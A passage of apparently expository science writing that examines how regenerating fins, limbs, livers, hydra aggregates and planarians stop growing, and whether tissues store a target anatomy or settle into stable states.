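In a study of fin bone, Rich, Lu and colleagues found a signal that behaves almost exactly like the error in a thermostat. In *Decaying and expanding Erk gradients process memory of skeletal size* (2025; published in *Nature Physics* in August 2026), they measured the activity of Erk, an enzyme that promotes cell division, in the bone-forming cells of regrowing rays. When a drug blocked Erk activity for a day, rays grew by an average of 7 micrometres instead of 131.

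As a ray regrew, its average Erk activity fell nearly in proportion to the share of the lost length still missing, from about 0.24 units when 40% had returned to about 0.16 when 60% had. The relationship was the same in rays that had lost 0.7 mm and rays that had lost 4 mm. Growth stopped when the activity was close to zero. Rich and colleagues describe the gradients of Erk activity as rulers that measure past growth and determine future growth.

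Yet their explanation does not involve any comparison with a finished fin. It has these steps:

1. Within three days of the cut, skin cells near the tip begin to make Fgf20a, a protein that promotes growth. There is about one such cell for every micrometre of ray lost.
2. Most of these cells soon stop making it, and by the tenth day production is close to its level before the injury.
3. The growing tissue carries the protein along and spreads it over a greater length.
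4. As the protein becomes diluted and breaks down, Erk activity falls, fewer cells divide, and growth ends.

The explanation works only if the protein lasts about four days or more, which is unusually long. To check this, Rich and colleagues stopped the fish from making new proteins for 12 hours. Erk activity changed no more than it did in untreated fish.

The *longfin* mutants are a more demanding test because their fins do not regain their previous proportions. Rays in the middle overgrow, while those on the lower side fall short. Erk activity in these fish tracked how much of a ray's eventual length had regrown, rather than how much of the lost length had. The lower rays had formed only 0.4 Fgf20a-producing cells per micrometre lost, so the shortfall was already visible in the first days. From the decline in Erk activity, Rich and colleagues estimated that the growth signal lasts about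 6 days in *longfin* fish and 3.8 in normal fish. In their model, this difference produces a fin about 1.5 times as long for the same number of source cells, which matched the real fins.

Nobody has yet directly changed the number of source cells and measured the resulting fin. Another protein may also be doing the work attributed to Fgf20a. The larger gap is at the first step, where it is unclear how the number of source cells comes to match the length lost. If the fin stores its length anywhere, the stored value would have to act at this step.

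Stewart and colleagues would say that the thickness of the stump is enough. Autumn, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Growth patterns of caudal fin rays*, conclude instead that a ray's growth depends both on signals from the rest of the fin and on an identity that the local tissue remembers. Surette, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *Caudal fin shape imprinted during late zebrafish embryogenesis*, traced part of this information back to the embryo. They briefly switched on extra Sonic hedgehog, a signalling protein, in two-day-old fish, before the fin had any rays. The adults' central rays were often more than 85% as long as the outermost ones, compared with about 65% in normal fish, so the fin was triangular instead of forked, and it grew back triangular after a cut. The cells may have remembered the new shape, or the central rays may just have become thicker. Measuring the rays' thickness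 would help to decide between these explanations.

### The axolotl's tiny limb

Salamander limbs stop growing somewhat differently from how Levin's argument assumes. In *Neural control of growth and size in the axolotl limb regenerate*, Wells, Kelley and colleagues (2021) followed axolotls, a kind of salamander, that were 10 cm long when they lost a limb. After 38 days the new limb had its digits but was much too small for the animal. It then grew by about 0.04 cm a day for four weeks and 0.02 cm a day for another nine, until it was in proportion. The limb's form was therefore complete about three months before it reached the right size for the body. Axolotls grow throughout life, so the limb never stopped growing, but its growth slowed until it stayed in proportion to the body.

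Wells and colleagues see this as evidence against a set point for size, since the finished limb is longer than the one the animal lost. The difference in length rules out a fixed target length but not a fixed ratio of limb to body.

The limb's nerves are part of the explanation. Cutting all of them while the limb was still tiny made it grow nine times more slowly. Tiny limbs also have more nerve for their thickness than finished ones, and Wells and colleagues suggest that growth slows as the tissue outgrows its nerve supply. This would resemble the dilution of the growth signal in the fin.

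They then moved blastemas between large and small siblings. Grafts from large donors started out twice as long as those from small donors, but on hosts of similar size the difference disappeared within 18 days. The limbs ended up longer on large hosts, so the final length is apparently not fixed in the blastema. Large hosts have thicker nerves, which could explain the result. But host size was not the only difference between the groups, because the grafts on large hosts grew on a limb, while those on small hosts grew on the flank, where there was room for them.

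Wells and colleagues tested the effect of the nerves separately from that of the rest of the host by supplying each graft with a ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells, from another axolotl. The host's size then made no difference to the size of the limb. Ganglia from large donors sent more nerve fibres into the new limbs, but these limbs were no longer than the others, so the quantity of nerve alone cannot set limb size. The transplanted ganglia had lost their connection to the spinal cord and contained only sensory neurons, and either fact might explain why they did not control size.

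Two older results count against a stored ratio, though not decisively. Repeatedly removing an axolotl's limb buds leaves it with miniature limbs that never catch up with the body. But these limbs also have few nerves, so they may be unable to catch up. When Ross Harrison grafted limb buds from a large salamander species onto a smaller one, the limbs grew larger than those of either species. This suggests that the bud's own capacity for growth combined with a growth-promoting factor from the host, since neither animal should have had a target of that size.

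### The liver restores its mass but not its shape

In 1931 George Higgins and Reuben Anderson removed about two-thirds of the liver from rats by cutting away whole lobes. The remaining lobes grew until the liver had roughly its old mass, but the missing lobes did not grow back. A mechanism that compared the liver's shape with a target should still have detected a large error when growth stopped. Adult liver cells may be unable to build a new lobe, but their growth stops anyway, so whatever stops it does not require the normal shape to return.

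The liver seems to respond to how well it is serving the body. In 1967 Frederick Moolten and Nancy Bucher connected the bloodstreams of rats that had lost part of the liver and intact rats. Cells in the intact livers began to copy their DNA, as they do before dividing. One of the signals is probably bile acid, which the liver makes and takes back up from the blood, so a smaller liver has more to handle for its size. Wendong Huang and colleagues reported in 2006 that extra bile acid speeds up regrowth in mice and lower levels slow it. Healthy mice that ate extra bile acid also grew larger livers, so the liver passes a version of the lamp test.

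Transplants support the same conclusion. When surgeons put livers from small dogs into large dogs, the livers grew to suit their new hosts. The donor liver did not need a stored record of the large dog's liver size, because the large dog's body determined the demand on it.

### Does any of these rules need a stored whole?

The liver has the best-known stopping rule of these organs. It corrects departures from something like a set point, but that set point is closer to an amount of work than to an anatomy, so the liver does not have a plan of its own structure. In the zebrafish fin, the evidence favours a quantity that the stump fixes early and that then runs down, but the origin of that quantity is unknown. Nerves clearly play a role in the size of an axolotl limb, but the rule that determines it is still unknown. In planarians, the balance between new and dying cells can account for much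 of an organ's size.

None of the rules with good experimental support requires a representation of the whole organ. The mismatch rule comes closest, because the position values of all the cells together amount to a map of the limb. Rich and colleagues mention two proteins, Prod1 and Tig1, that are graded from base to tip in salamander limbs and could form part of such a map. But each cell would hold only its own position value, and growth would stop when neighbouring cells had adjacent values, whether or not the limb had the right number of hands.

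## Sponges and hydras rebuilt from separated cells

After a cut or a graft, most of the surviving cells still have their old neighbours. A planarian fragment keeps some of its muscle and the position signals that muscle produces, and a salamander's stump keeps whatever information its cells carry about their position. If the arrangement of the cells is a map of the body, part of the map survives. Breaking an animal into single cells and mixing them destroys that arrangement, so it is the harshest test of whether cells need a surviving map to build a body.

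After separation, each cell may retain some record of where it came from. If every cell crawled back to its old neighbours, the old body would reappear. Experimenters therefore have to show that the cells form a new pattern rather than just reassemble the old one.

### Wilson's sponges

In 1907 the zoologist H. V. Wilson reported that sponges could rebuild themselves from separated cells. His paper *Development of Sponges from Dissociated Tissue Cells* describes how he cut up a red oyster sponge, *Microciona prolifera*, wrapped the pieces in fine cloth and squeezed the cloth under seawater. Cells streamed out in red clouds and settled to the bottom.

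The cells began to stick together at once and within minutes formed small clumps, which merged and spread over glass slides as a thin crust. Wilson hung the slides in the harbour, and within a week the crust had pores, canals and the chambers whose beating cells drive water through a sponge. After one or two months the new sponges had the skeleton typical of their species, and many contained reproductive bodies.

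Sponges are a fairly weak test of whether cells restore a particular anatomy. Wilson noted that sponges can merge or divide at almost any time, and he thought a new sponge's size depended on its success in finding food and surviving enemies, not on any internal law. It is therefore hard to say what would have counted as a mistake in rebuilding one, as it is with xenobots.

Wilson also tried two other species, whose cells formed clumps but never became sponges. He suspected that they were less hardy or needed better conditions, but later work showed that such failures are common. According to *Whole-Body Regeneration in Sponges*, a 2021 review, researchers have tested more than 40 species, and the cells of only 11 can rebuild a working sponge. Eerkes-Medrano, Feehan and Leys also concluded in *Sponge cell aggregation* (2015) that the ability is less widespread than biologists had thought.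 In most species the cells either don't clump or stop developing once the clump has a skin.

Whether separated cells can rebuild a sponge depends partly on which types are present. Researchers separated the cell types of the freshwater sponge *Ephydatia fluviatilis* by density. Archaeocytes, which are mobile cells that can turn into other types, built a complete sponge by themselves. A mixture of all the other types formed only a ball with a skin. Most of the original sponge's parts were missing when the archaeocytes were alone, so they must have built a new sponge rather than reassembled the old one.

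### Sorting by adhesion

Wilson also mixed red *Microciona* cells with greenish cells from another sponge, *Lissodendoryx*. Clumps generally merged with others of the same color. A few red and green clumps merged, but these unions apparently did not last. A week later the red tissue had developed chambers and canals, while the green tissue beside it had not.

Sponge cells stick together with the help of a large molecular complex called the aggregation factor, which links receptors on neighbouring cells. In the 1960s the biologist Malcolm Steinberg proposed a more general explanation of sorting, in which cells separate for much the same reason as oil and water. As they jostle about, they exchange weak contacts for stronger ones. Suppose a contact between two A cells has a strength of 10 and one between two B cells has a strength of 4. The outcome then depends on how strongly A sticks to B:

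- Above 7, the average of the two, the cells stay mixed.
- Between 4 and 7, the A cells form a ball and the B cells cover it.
- Below 4, the B cells cover only part of the ball, and at zero the two types separate completely.

In 1994 Steinberg and Masatoshi Takeichi tested this with cells that made different amounts of the same adhesion protein. The cells with less of the protein surrounded those with more, as Steinberg's account predicts, and no cell had to detect that it was on the wrong side of a boundary.

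Adhesion helps explain the first stage of rebuilding a hydra. A hydra is a small freshwater animal with a tubular body, a mouth and tentacles at one end and a sticky foot at the other. Its wall has an outer layer, the ectoderm, and an inner layer, the endoderm. *Hydroidfest 2016*, a conference report, describes time-lapse recordings by Olivier Cochet-Escartin in which mixed cells from the two layers separated much like oil and water. The process is partly active, since ectodermal cells quickly re-form a sheet that spreads over the cells stuck to it. But sorting produces only a ball with two layers and cannot explain why one part of the ball becomes a head.

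### From a pellet of cells to a hydra

Gierer, Berking and colleagues (1972), in *Regeneration of Hydra from Reaggregated Cells*, broke up hydras by forcing them through the narrow opening of a pipette 10 to 20 times. They let the larger pieces sink, spun the remaining cells into a pellet and gradually replaced the culture medium with ordinary hydra water.

The pellet of hydra cells became a smooth, firm ball within six hours and a hollow sphere after 20 to 30. Tentacle buds appeared at 40 to 48 hours, usually scattered over the surface. Mouth regions followed after about two and a half to three days. The tentacles then gathered around the mouths or disappeared into the tissue, and by the fifth or sixth day the animal could eat. Aggregates of 50,000 to 300,000 cells always regenerated. Only 10 to 50% of those with 20,000 cells did, and smaller aggregates remained hollow spheres. An adult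 hydra has about 100,000 cells.

Gierer and colleagues checked whether small scraps of intact hydra might have survived the pipette and guided the other cells. They prepared a suspension with 70,000 epithelial cells, the cells that form the two layers. Only 9%, or about 6,300, were in clumps of five to ten, and none were in larger ones. Two days later the aggregate contained 33,000 epithelial cells, although hardly any had divided, so most must have come from single cells or clumps of two to four.

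Aggregates made only from the middle of the body also formed heads. They contained no head cells to start with, so their cells were not simply returning to their old positions.

But the cells kept some trace of their origin. Gierer and colleagues divided the middle of the body into an upper zone, nearer the head, and a lower zone, made separate aggregates from each, and stacked them in threes. When upper cells were at both ends and lower cells in the middle, heads always formed at the ends. In the reverse order, heads always formed in the middle, though 9 of 20 stacks also had single tentacles at the ends. Mixing had destroyed any common direction among the cells, so the position of the head depended on some property that was stronger in cells from nearer the old head. In a thoroughly mixed aggregate, this property is scattered at random and no longer indicates where the head was.

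Technau, Cramer von Laue and colleagues (2000), in *Parameters of self-organization in Hydra aggregates*, found that a cluster of 5 to 15 epithelial cells was enough to start a head and that it inhibited other heads up to about 1 mm away.

### How a uniform tissue can form a peak

In 1972 Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt also published a model of how such a cluster could arise in nearly uniform tissue. It has two substances. An activator promotes its own production and that of an inhibitor, which suppresses the activator and spreads further. One common form of the equations is:

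∂a/∂t = ρa²/h − μa + σ + Dₐ ∂²a/∂x²

∂h/∂t = ρa² − νh + Dₕ ∂²h/∂x²

Here a and h are the concentrations of activator and inhibitor at position x and time t, ρ is the strength of production, and μ and ν are the fractions of activator and inhibitor that break down per unit of time. The term σ is a small constant supply of activator, and Dₐ and Dₕ describe how fast the two substances diffuse.

Suppose ρ and μ are 1, ν is 2 and σ is small enough to ignore. Uniform tissue is then in balance when both concentrations are 2. A small disturbance has these effects:

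1. Chance raises the activator at one spot from 2 to 2.2. Its production there becomes 2.2²/2, or 2.42, while its loss is 2.2, so it rises further.
2. The spot also makes more inhibitor, but most of this spreads away. If the extra inhibitor stayed, its concentration would rise to 2.42, activator production would fall to 2.0, and the disturbance would die out.
3. The inhibitor reaches the surrounding tissue. If it rises to 2.1 there, activator production falls to about 1.9, below the loss of 2, so the activator declines.
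4. As the peak grows, inhibitor builds up inside it and activator leaks out at its edges. The peak stops growing when production balances these losses.

With these numbers, tiny disturbances grow only if the inhibitor diffuses at least about 12 times as fast as the activator. The Max Planck Institute for Biology's *Beta-catenin and WNT expression in hydra show features expected for the activator* reports that the aggregate experiments gave a ratio of about 20 between the ranges of inhibition and activation, close to the value in the simulations.

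The inhibitor's limited range also explains why larger tissue forms more peaks. On a ball 0.4 mm across, the point opposite a head is about 0.6 mm away over the surface, well within the 1 mm range over which a head can inhibit others. On a ball 1 mm across, that point is nearly 1.6 mm away, and so little inhibitor reaches it that the constant supply σ can start a second peak. Peaks start most easily where ρ is highest, so the model also accounts for the stacked aggregates if ρ is higher in cells from near the old head.

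The peak is an attractor of the two reactions combined with diffusion. The equations contain no value for the number of heads and no description of a hydra.

The model works, but hydras may work differently. Wnt signalling, which promotes tails in planarians, promotes heads in hydras and is a plausible activator. But Mercker, Kazarnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual inhibition model of pattern formation*, point out that nobody has found an inhibitor that both diffuses and appears where the model requires it. They also cite evidence that a hydra regrows its head poorly when the old one is removed by tightening a hair around the body, which leaves no open wound. In the classic model, tiny fluctuations should be enough to start head formation, so a wound should not matter. Vogg, Galliot and Tsiairis, in a primer on hydra regeneration, also highlight results that cast doubt on the model.

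Mercker and colleagues propose a different circuit built from known proteins. Wnt activity and the protein HyDkk1/2/4-A suppress each other, so Wnt promotes itself indirectly by suppressing its inhibitor. Wnt proteins that spread through the tissue also switch on a second inhibitor, HyDkk1/2/4-C, which limits Wnt activity further away. In simulations, small aggregates formed one head and large ones formed several.

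Their model also includes a slow memory of position, which could correspond to the trace that Gierer and colleagues found. Nobody knows what this memory consists of. It starts random in the simulated aggregates, and Wnt activity then builds it up where a head forms. The memory helps stabilise the new pattern but does not contain it beforehand.

### Actin fibres and stretching

Fibres inside a hydra's cells, as well as chemical concentrations, could carry information about the body's axis. The ectodermal cells contain contractile fibres of the protein actin, which run from head to foot. In 2017 Anton Livshits, Kinneret Keren and colleagues reported that a piece cut from a hydra keeps parallel fibres as it folds into a hollow ball, and that the new animal's axis lines up with them. A cut piece therefore inherits a direction from its parent.

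An aggregate cannot inherit an overall direction in this way, because separation mixes up the cells and the fibres disappear. Bailles, Serafini and colleagues (2025), in *Anisotropic stretch biases the self-organization of actin fibers in multicellular Hydra aggregates*, followed the return of order in aggregates made only from the middle of the body. They used this measure:

S = ⟨cos 2θ⟩

The angle θ is the difference between a fibre's direction and the prevailing direction nearby, and the brackets denote an average. The angle is doubled because a fibre has no front or back, so turning it by 180° changes nothing. S is 1 when all the fibres are parallel and 0 when their directions are random. S rose from 0.47 at 16 hours to 0.77 at 115 hours. The first value is probably too high, since few fibres existed by then and the measure evidently reflected other features of the images. In the same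 period, the distance over which fibres pointed in similar directions grew from about 17 to 94 micrometres.

The order increased unevenly across the aggregate, as small patches of parallel fibres grew and fused. One would expect this pattern if neighbouring cells aligned with one another. A single chemical gradient across the whole aggregate should have aligned the fibres more uniformly.

Bailles and colleagues then tested what could align the fibres. Changing an aggregate's shape had little direct effect. In sausage-shaped aggregates the fibres tended to run lengthwise at the tips but not in the middle, and the number of heads still depended on size, as in round ones.

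Stretching had a much stronger effect. Hydra aggregates swell as they take in water, so Bailles and colleagues enclosed them in a gel with a single hole 0.2 mm wide. The tissue bulged into the hole, and fibres lined up along the direction of stretching, typically within about five hours. The team stained six aggregates for *Wnt3*, a gene active where a head forms, and found no sign of a head at the tip of the bulge. Stretching can therefore align fibres without chemical signals from a head already at that spot.

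This doesn't yet show that stretching decides where the body axis will be. The alignment near the centre of the aggregates faded over the next few days, and the aggregates often rotated in the gel, so the long-term effect couldn't be followed reliably. In the simulations by Mercker and colleagues, chemical signals alone produced an axis, without mechanics affecting those signals. But earlier experiments found that stretching increases *Wnt3* activity, so stretching and chemical signalling may well reinforce each other in a real hydra.

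### A body without a surviving map

These experiments show that cells can form an organised body after losing their original arrangement, though they still have their genomes, their receptors and perhaps traces of their old positions. Like hydras, sea anemones have a nervous system and can re-form from separated cells. AlphaGalileo's *How sea anemone cells reform into an organism* (2026) reports that randomly assembled clusters of sea anemone cells become complete animals within days, and that a signalling pathway called Notch controls the formation of their axis.

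A large hydra aggregate grows more than one head, as if each head prevented others from forming within a certain distance. It does not scale a single body plan to the amount of tissue available, as Driesch's merged sea urchin embryos did. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that every cell carries a description of the whole animal, which guides the group once the cells have come together.

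Misplaced tentacles disappear, which looks more like error correction. But a new head could cause this by changing the signals around it, without anything comparing the aggregate with a complete hydra.

The aggregate eventually produces normal anatomy. Gierer and colleagues found that the tissue gradually divided among the heads, and after several weeks there were several normal hydras, which could reproduce by budding. This could count as a late success if the cells were aiming at a normal hydra, but it doesn't fit the idea that the aggregate as a whole had the goal of becoming one hydra. We would expect an aggregate with that goal to lose its extra heads and stay in one piece. Instead it splits up, so the group that supposedly had the goal no longer exists when normal anatomy appears.

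## Is the target stored, or is it only a stable state?

A hydra aggregate can form a head without any record of one, because a peak of activator is a stable state of its chemistry. A thermostat also brings a room to a stable temperature, but it has a setting that someone can read off the dial. The aggregate and the thermostat can recover from a disturbance in the same way.

### Two explanations with the same equation

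Let x be some measurable feature of a body, such as the percentage of its length that is head, and let s be the value that x normally reaches. A controller that compares x with a stored value of s, and corrects the difference at a rate k, follows this equation:

dx/dt = −k(x − s)

The alternative is that the tissue slides into a stable state, like the ball in the bowl of syrup. The height of the bowl at each value of x is

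V(x) = (k/2)(x − s)²

The ball moves downhill at a speed proportional to the slope, which is k(x − s), so its equation is also dx/dt = −k(x − s). In both cases the solution is

x(t) = s + (x₀ − s)e^(−kt)

where x₀ is the starting value. If s is 40% and k is 0.1 per day, a worm that starts with 25% head has about 34% after ten days and 38% after twenty. A worm that starts with 60% has about 47% and then 43%. Both explanations predict all of these figures, so more starting points or more precise measurements would not help to decide between them.

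Almost any smooth bowl would give the same match, because near the bottom the slope is roughly proportional to the distance from the lowest point. A great many stable systems therefore look like controllers after a small disturbance. The planarian eye described earlier is one example. If x is its number of cells, it grows by 10 − 0.05x cells a day, which we can rewrite as −0.05(x − 200), the form of a controller with a target of 200 cells. So equifinality alone can't show that a target is stored.

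### What would count as a stored target

The two explanations differ in what s is. In a thermostat, s is the position of a dial, while in the eye it is just the ratio of two rates. A body has a stored target if it contains a variable that is physically separate from the anatomy it concerns, that can change while that anatomy stays the same, and that the cells respond to when something disturbs the body.

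In the equation above, x starts to move as soon as s changes, just as a heater comes on when someone turns up the dial. If an animal's target changed without any visible effect, something would have to keep the new target out of use until an injury. We can represent this with a factor g, which is 0 in an intact body and 1 after a cut:

dx/dt = −kg(x − s)

This calls for a stricter version of the earlier test, which cut animals again after a brief treatment. Experimenters need to find treated animals that look normal while intact but regenerate differently when cut.

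### Goals as attractors

For the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, whether a system has a goal would not depend on this result. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) interprets a goal as an attractor of a system kept far from equilibrium by a continuing supply of energy. Heylighen argues that this explains equifinality, plasticity, persistence and negative feedback without any mysterious forces.

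The energy condition excludes the ball in the bowl. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) questions the condition because it also excludes Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life that has no explicit energy but meets many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness. The paper suggests that the shape of the basin around an attractor might be enough to measure goal-directedness, but leaves the question open.

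By Heylighen's definition, an embryo that recovers from a cut has a goal whether or not it stores a target, because its cells burn fuel and its normal anatomy is an attractor. This use of the word is consistent, but an experimenter can't use it to determine whether the embryo contains anything that could be rewritten, which is what matters most to Levin.

In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, Levin and Chris Fields describe the preferred states of a living system as attractors. But Levin also claims that the target is a set point that experience can alter without changing the underlying machinery. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* he cites deer antlers, which fall off and regrow every year. If a deer injures an antler, the antlers it grows in later years can have an extra branch at the same place. Cells in the scalp must somehow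 keep a trace of the injury for months after the antler has fallen off.

A record of where the damage occurred would be enough to explain this case of memory. The cells would not need a description of the whole antler.

Levin also points out that some planarians regenerate almost perfectly even though their cells have accumulated so many mutations that they don't all have the same number of chromosomes. This shows that regeneration tolerates a lot of genetic variation. It is weaker evidence that the anatomy is stored outside the genome, because the genes most important to the body plan could still work in nearly every cell.

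### Normal-looking worms that grow two heads

The best-known evidence for a rewritable target comes from Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*. They cut the heads and tails off *Dugesia japonica* planarians from a single clonal line and kept the trunks in octanol for the first three days. Octanol blocks the gap junctions between cells, and it leaves the worm's tissues within about a day of washing. After three weeks, 25% of the nearly 600 worms had two heads, 72% looked normal, and the rest had no eyes.

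An experimenter would usually assume that the drug had failed to affect the normal-looking worms. Durant and colleagues cut them again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the first cut, and 23% grew two heads. Untreated fragments of this size never did so in their experience. They then tried other combinations of worm and treatment:

| Worms before the new cut | Treatment after the cut | Result |
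|---|---|---|
| Normal-looking, once treated with octanol | water | 23% of 155 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, once treated with octanol | octanol again | 24.5% of 439 grew two heads |
| Normal-looking, once treated with octanol | SCH-28080 | 1% of 100 grew two heads |
| Two-headed | water | all 100 grew two heads |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 34% of 102 grew one head |

SCH-28080 blocks a pump in the cell membrane and makes the inside of planarian cells more negative. After the compound returned worms to having one head, they kept growing one head through at least four more rounds of cutting.

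Durant and colleagues looked for differences between the normal-looking worms and untreated ones. The normal-looking worms had no head tissue in their tails, one of the earliest genes active in a new head was active only at the front, and a gene typical of tails was active in the usual place. Their dividing neoblasts were also distributed normally. In an untreated worm, cells near the head are less negative inside than cells near the tail. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that the normal-looking worms that later grew two heads also had a less negative region at the tail.

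The voltage pattern comes close to meeting the three conditions for a stored target. It differs while the visible anatomy is normal, the difference lasts for weeks, and it predicts what happens after a cut. Changing the voltage with a drug also changes the result, so voltage is probably part of the cause. However, the dye reached only the outermost layers of cells, and the comparison focused on worms that later grew two heads. We would also need to know how often worms with the same voltage pattern grew only one head to judge how well voltage predicts the outcome.

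### A switch or a picture?

The two-headed worms don't settle whether the target is stored. A fragment from the middle of one had a head on each side of it, so its tissue may have head-like signals at both ends. It could regrow two heads because of its present state, without a separate record. The octanol worms are better evidence than two-headed worms with a silenced beta-catenin gene, because experimenters had washed the octanol out.

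Explaining the normal-looking worms does seem to require a hidden variable. It is harder to say what that variable specifies, but the proportions in the table help. Suppose that, of 100 normal-looking worms, 25 have a stored target of two heads and 75 have a stored target of one. The first cut would produce 25 two-headed worms, and cutting the other 75 again should produce none. But if every worm has a 25% chance of growing two heads each time it is cut, about 19 of those 75 should grow two heads after the second cut. Durant and colleagues report that the same proportion recurs through repeated rounds of cutting, which fits the second explanation.

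The hidden state therefore seems to set the odds of growing a second head rather than specify two heads, because three-quarters of the worms with that state grow only one head. Two pieces of the same worm could also turn out differently, so even fragments of a single worm apparently did not share a fixed target.

Durant and colleagues' explanation is consistent with this. In their model, a signal that travels from head to tail through gap junctions normally ensures that the rear wound grows a tail. Octanol interrupts the signal, and the altered voltage at the tail then stops the signal from recovering. After another cut, head-forming and tail-forming processes compete, and the outcome is random. On this account, the treatment removed an influence that had made the usual result certain, rather than storing a new plan in the normal-looking worms.

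A hidden variable with two values may simply be a polarity switch. The points on a railway determine which of two lines a train takes, but they do not contain a map of either line. Similarly, the voltage at the rear of a fragment could determine whether the wound grows a head or a tail, while the ordinary machinery builds it. That machinery must already exist, since every planarian can make a head at a wound that faces forwards. *Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, including Levin, 2019) also models these outcomes as a choice of head-to-tail direction, and reports tests indicating that the nervous system helps to set that direction.

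If voltage stores a picture of the worm, that picture would contain much more than the direction of the body axis, and an experimenter should be able to change one detail at a time. For example, it should be possible to make a fragment grow a head half the usual size, and the same small head should then grow back after every later cut. Octanol did not produce a change this specific.

If a one-headed worm has a 75% chance of staying one-headed after each cut, the share still one-headed after n cuts is 0.75ⁿ, or about 24% after five. None of the two-headed worms returned to one head in plain water, so with enough cuts nearly all lines of worms would become two-headed. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) measures the strength of an attractor in a system affected by chance as the probability of entering a state minus the probability of leaving it. By that measure, two heads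 is the stronger attractor in these worms, although one head is the normal anatomy.

### How well established are the two-headed worms?

*Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* describes an earlier experiment by Levin's laboratory and its collaborators, in which two-headed worms stayed two-headed after being cut again in water. *Planarian regeneration in space* reports a later experiment, without octanol, in which 15 worms spent five weeks on the International Space Station after losing their heads and tails. One of them grew two heads, and did so again after another cut on Earth.

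Critics replied that two-headed worms arise spontaneously more often than this study implied. In *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration*, Levin's group answered that the critics' figures came largely from other species and that the group had observed many thousands of *D. japonica* over 17 years. The argument depends heavily on the true rate. The probability of seeing at least one two-headed worm among 15 fragments is about 1.5% if one fragment in 1,000 grows two heads by chance, and 14% if one in 100 does.

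Work from outside Levin's group supports the general idea that electricity affects the direction of a planarian's axis. *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* notes that Marsh and Beams used electricity to control the head-to-tail axis of planarian fragments in the 1940s and 1950s. But they studied fragments during regeneration, and the claim about memory rests on the normal-looking worms. It would therefore be especially valuable for an independent laboratory to repeat the experiment on those worms.

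### Heads that resemble those of other species

Octanol can change the shape of a flatworm's head as well as the number of heads, which makes the hidden variable look less like a switch. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2015) kept fragments of *Girardia dorotocephala*, a flatworm with a pointed head, in octanol for three days and then in water for a week. Octanol did not alter the genome, but only some of the more than 243 worms grew the usual head. Others grew a triangular head like that of *Dugesia japonica*, a rounded one like that of *Schmidtea mediterranea*, or a thick-necked one with cat-like ears like that of *Polycelis felina*.

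Emmons-Bell and colleagues placed landmarks on the heads and calculated how much the shapes differed after removing differences in size and rotation. A smaller number means a closer match:

| Octanol-treated head resembling | Difference from that species | Difference from untreated *G. dorotocephala* after 10 days' regrowth | Difference from uncut adult *G. dorotocephala* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D. japonica* | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
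| *P. felina* | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| *S. mediterranea* | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The paper emphasises that all three kinds of head are closer to the foreign species than to uncut adults of their own. Untreated worms that had regrown for the same ten days are a fairer comparison, because a young head may not have its final shape. By that comparison, only the *P. felina* type clearly resembles another species, and only five of those heads were measured. The supposed *S. mediterranea* heads were closer to real *D. japonica* (0.17) than to real *S. mediterranea*. The brains and the distribution of dividing cells shifted in the same direction as the heads, so the changes were not confined to the outline. But the evidence that several types of head exactly copied other species is weaker than the title suggests.

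Over 30 days, without another cut, the new triangular heads became indistinguishable from normal ones, and the rounded heads became more triangular. The voltage pattern, which octanol had broken into unusually many separate regions, also returned to normal in the remodelled worms. If *G. dorotocephala* has a stored target for its head, the treatment evidently left that target intact. But the heads could equally have been settling into a stable state, since nobody altered the shape they were returning to.

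Emmons-Bell and colleagues also built a computer model of the heads. In the model, fixed cells release a substance that repels mobile cells, and the mobile cells push the edge of the head outwards wherever they reach it. The modellers obtained all four shapes by switching off different groups of fixed cells and softening parts of the edge. They chose the arrangement to produce those shapes, so the match is weak evidence of how real worms work. But the model does show that a few local interactions can produce several distinct heads without a stored picture of any of them.

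### Position memory in axolotl limbs

Salamander limbs provide a clearer example of a stored variable, one whose molecules are known. Otsuki, Plattner and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration*, studied how axolotl cells remember whether they belong on the thumb (anterior) or little-finger (posterior) side of a limb. Regrowth depends on this difference because the two sides release different signals that sustain each other.

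Posterior cells retain a small amount of Hand2, a transcription factor, from the time when the limb first formed. After an amputation, the memory works as follows:

1. The amount of Hand2 in posterior cells rises.
2. Hand2 enables some of them to make Sonic hedgehog (Shh), a signalling protein.
3. Shh acts on nearby cells and makes them produce more Hand2.
4. When the limb is complete, the cells stop making Shh, but posterior cells keep a low level of Hand2 for the next amputation.

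Otsuki and colleagues moved anterior cells to the posterior side of a limb. The cells kept their anterior identity for two weeks, but switched on Hand2 when they joined the regrowth after an amputation. After a second amputation some also made Shh, so the change had lasted. A drug that blocks Shh signalling prevented the switch. A drug that activates the signalling gave anterior cells a lasting posterior memory during regrowth, but not in an uncut limb.

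By contrast, posterior cells moved to the anterior side kept their identity, and all three limbs regrew with an abnormal pattern after amputation. This is a good test of a stored variable because the limbs had finished forming when the cells arrived, and the information the cells carried affected limb anatomy only after amputation.

A simple equation shows how a brief signal can leave such a lasting change. Let h be the level of activity in a loop that promotes itself:

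dh/dt = 5h²/(4 + h²) − h

The loop is in balance when h is 0, 1 or 4, but the balance at 1 is unstable. If a signal raises h from 0 to 0.5, h falls back to 0 afterwards, but if the signal raises it to 2, h climbs to 4 and stays there. The memory is itself an attractor, so a value can be both stored and a stable state. The value counts as stored because it controls how the cell behaves after an amputation.

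The real loop is more complicated. Shh is absent from an intact limb, so something else must maintain Hand2 between injuries. Otsuki and colleagues also disagree with an earlier study that concluded Shh does not change position memory. They argue that the earlier team could not track the identity of individual cells and so might have missed the ones that changed.

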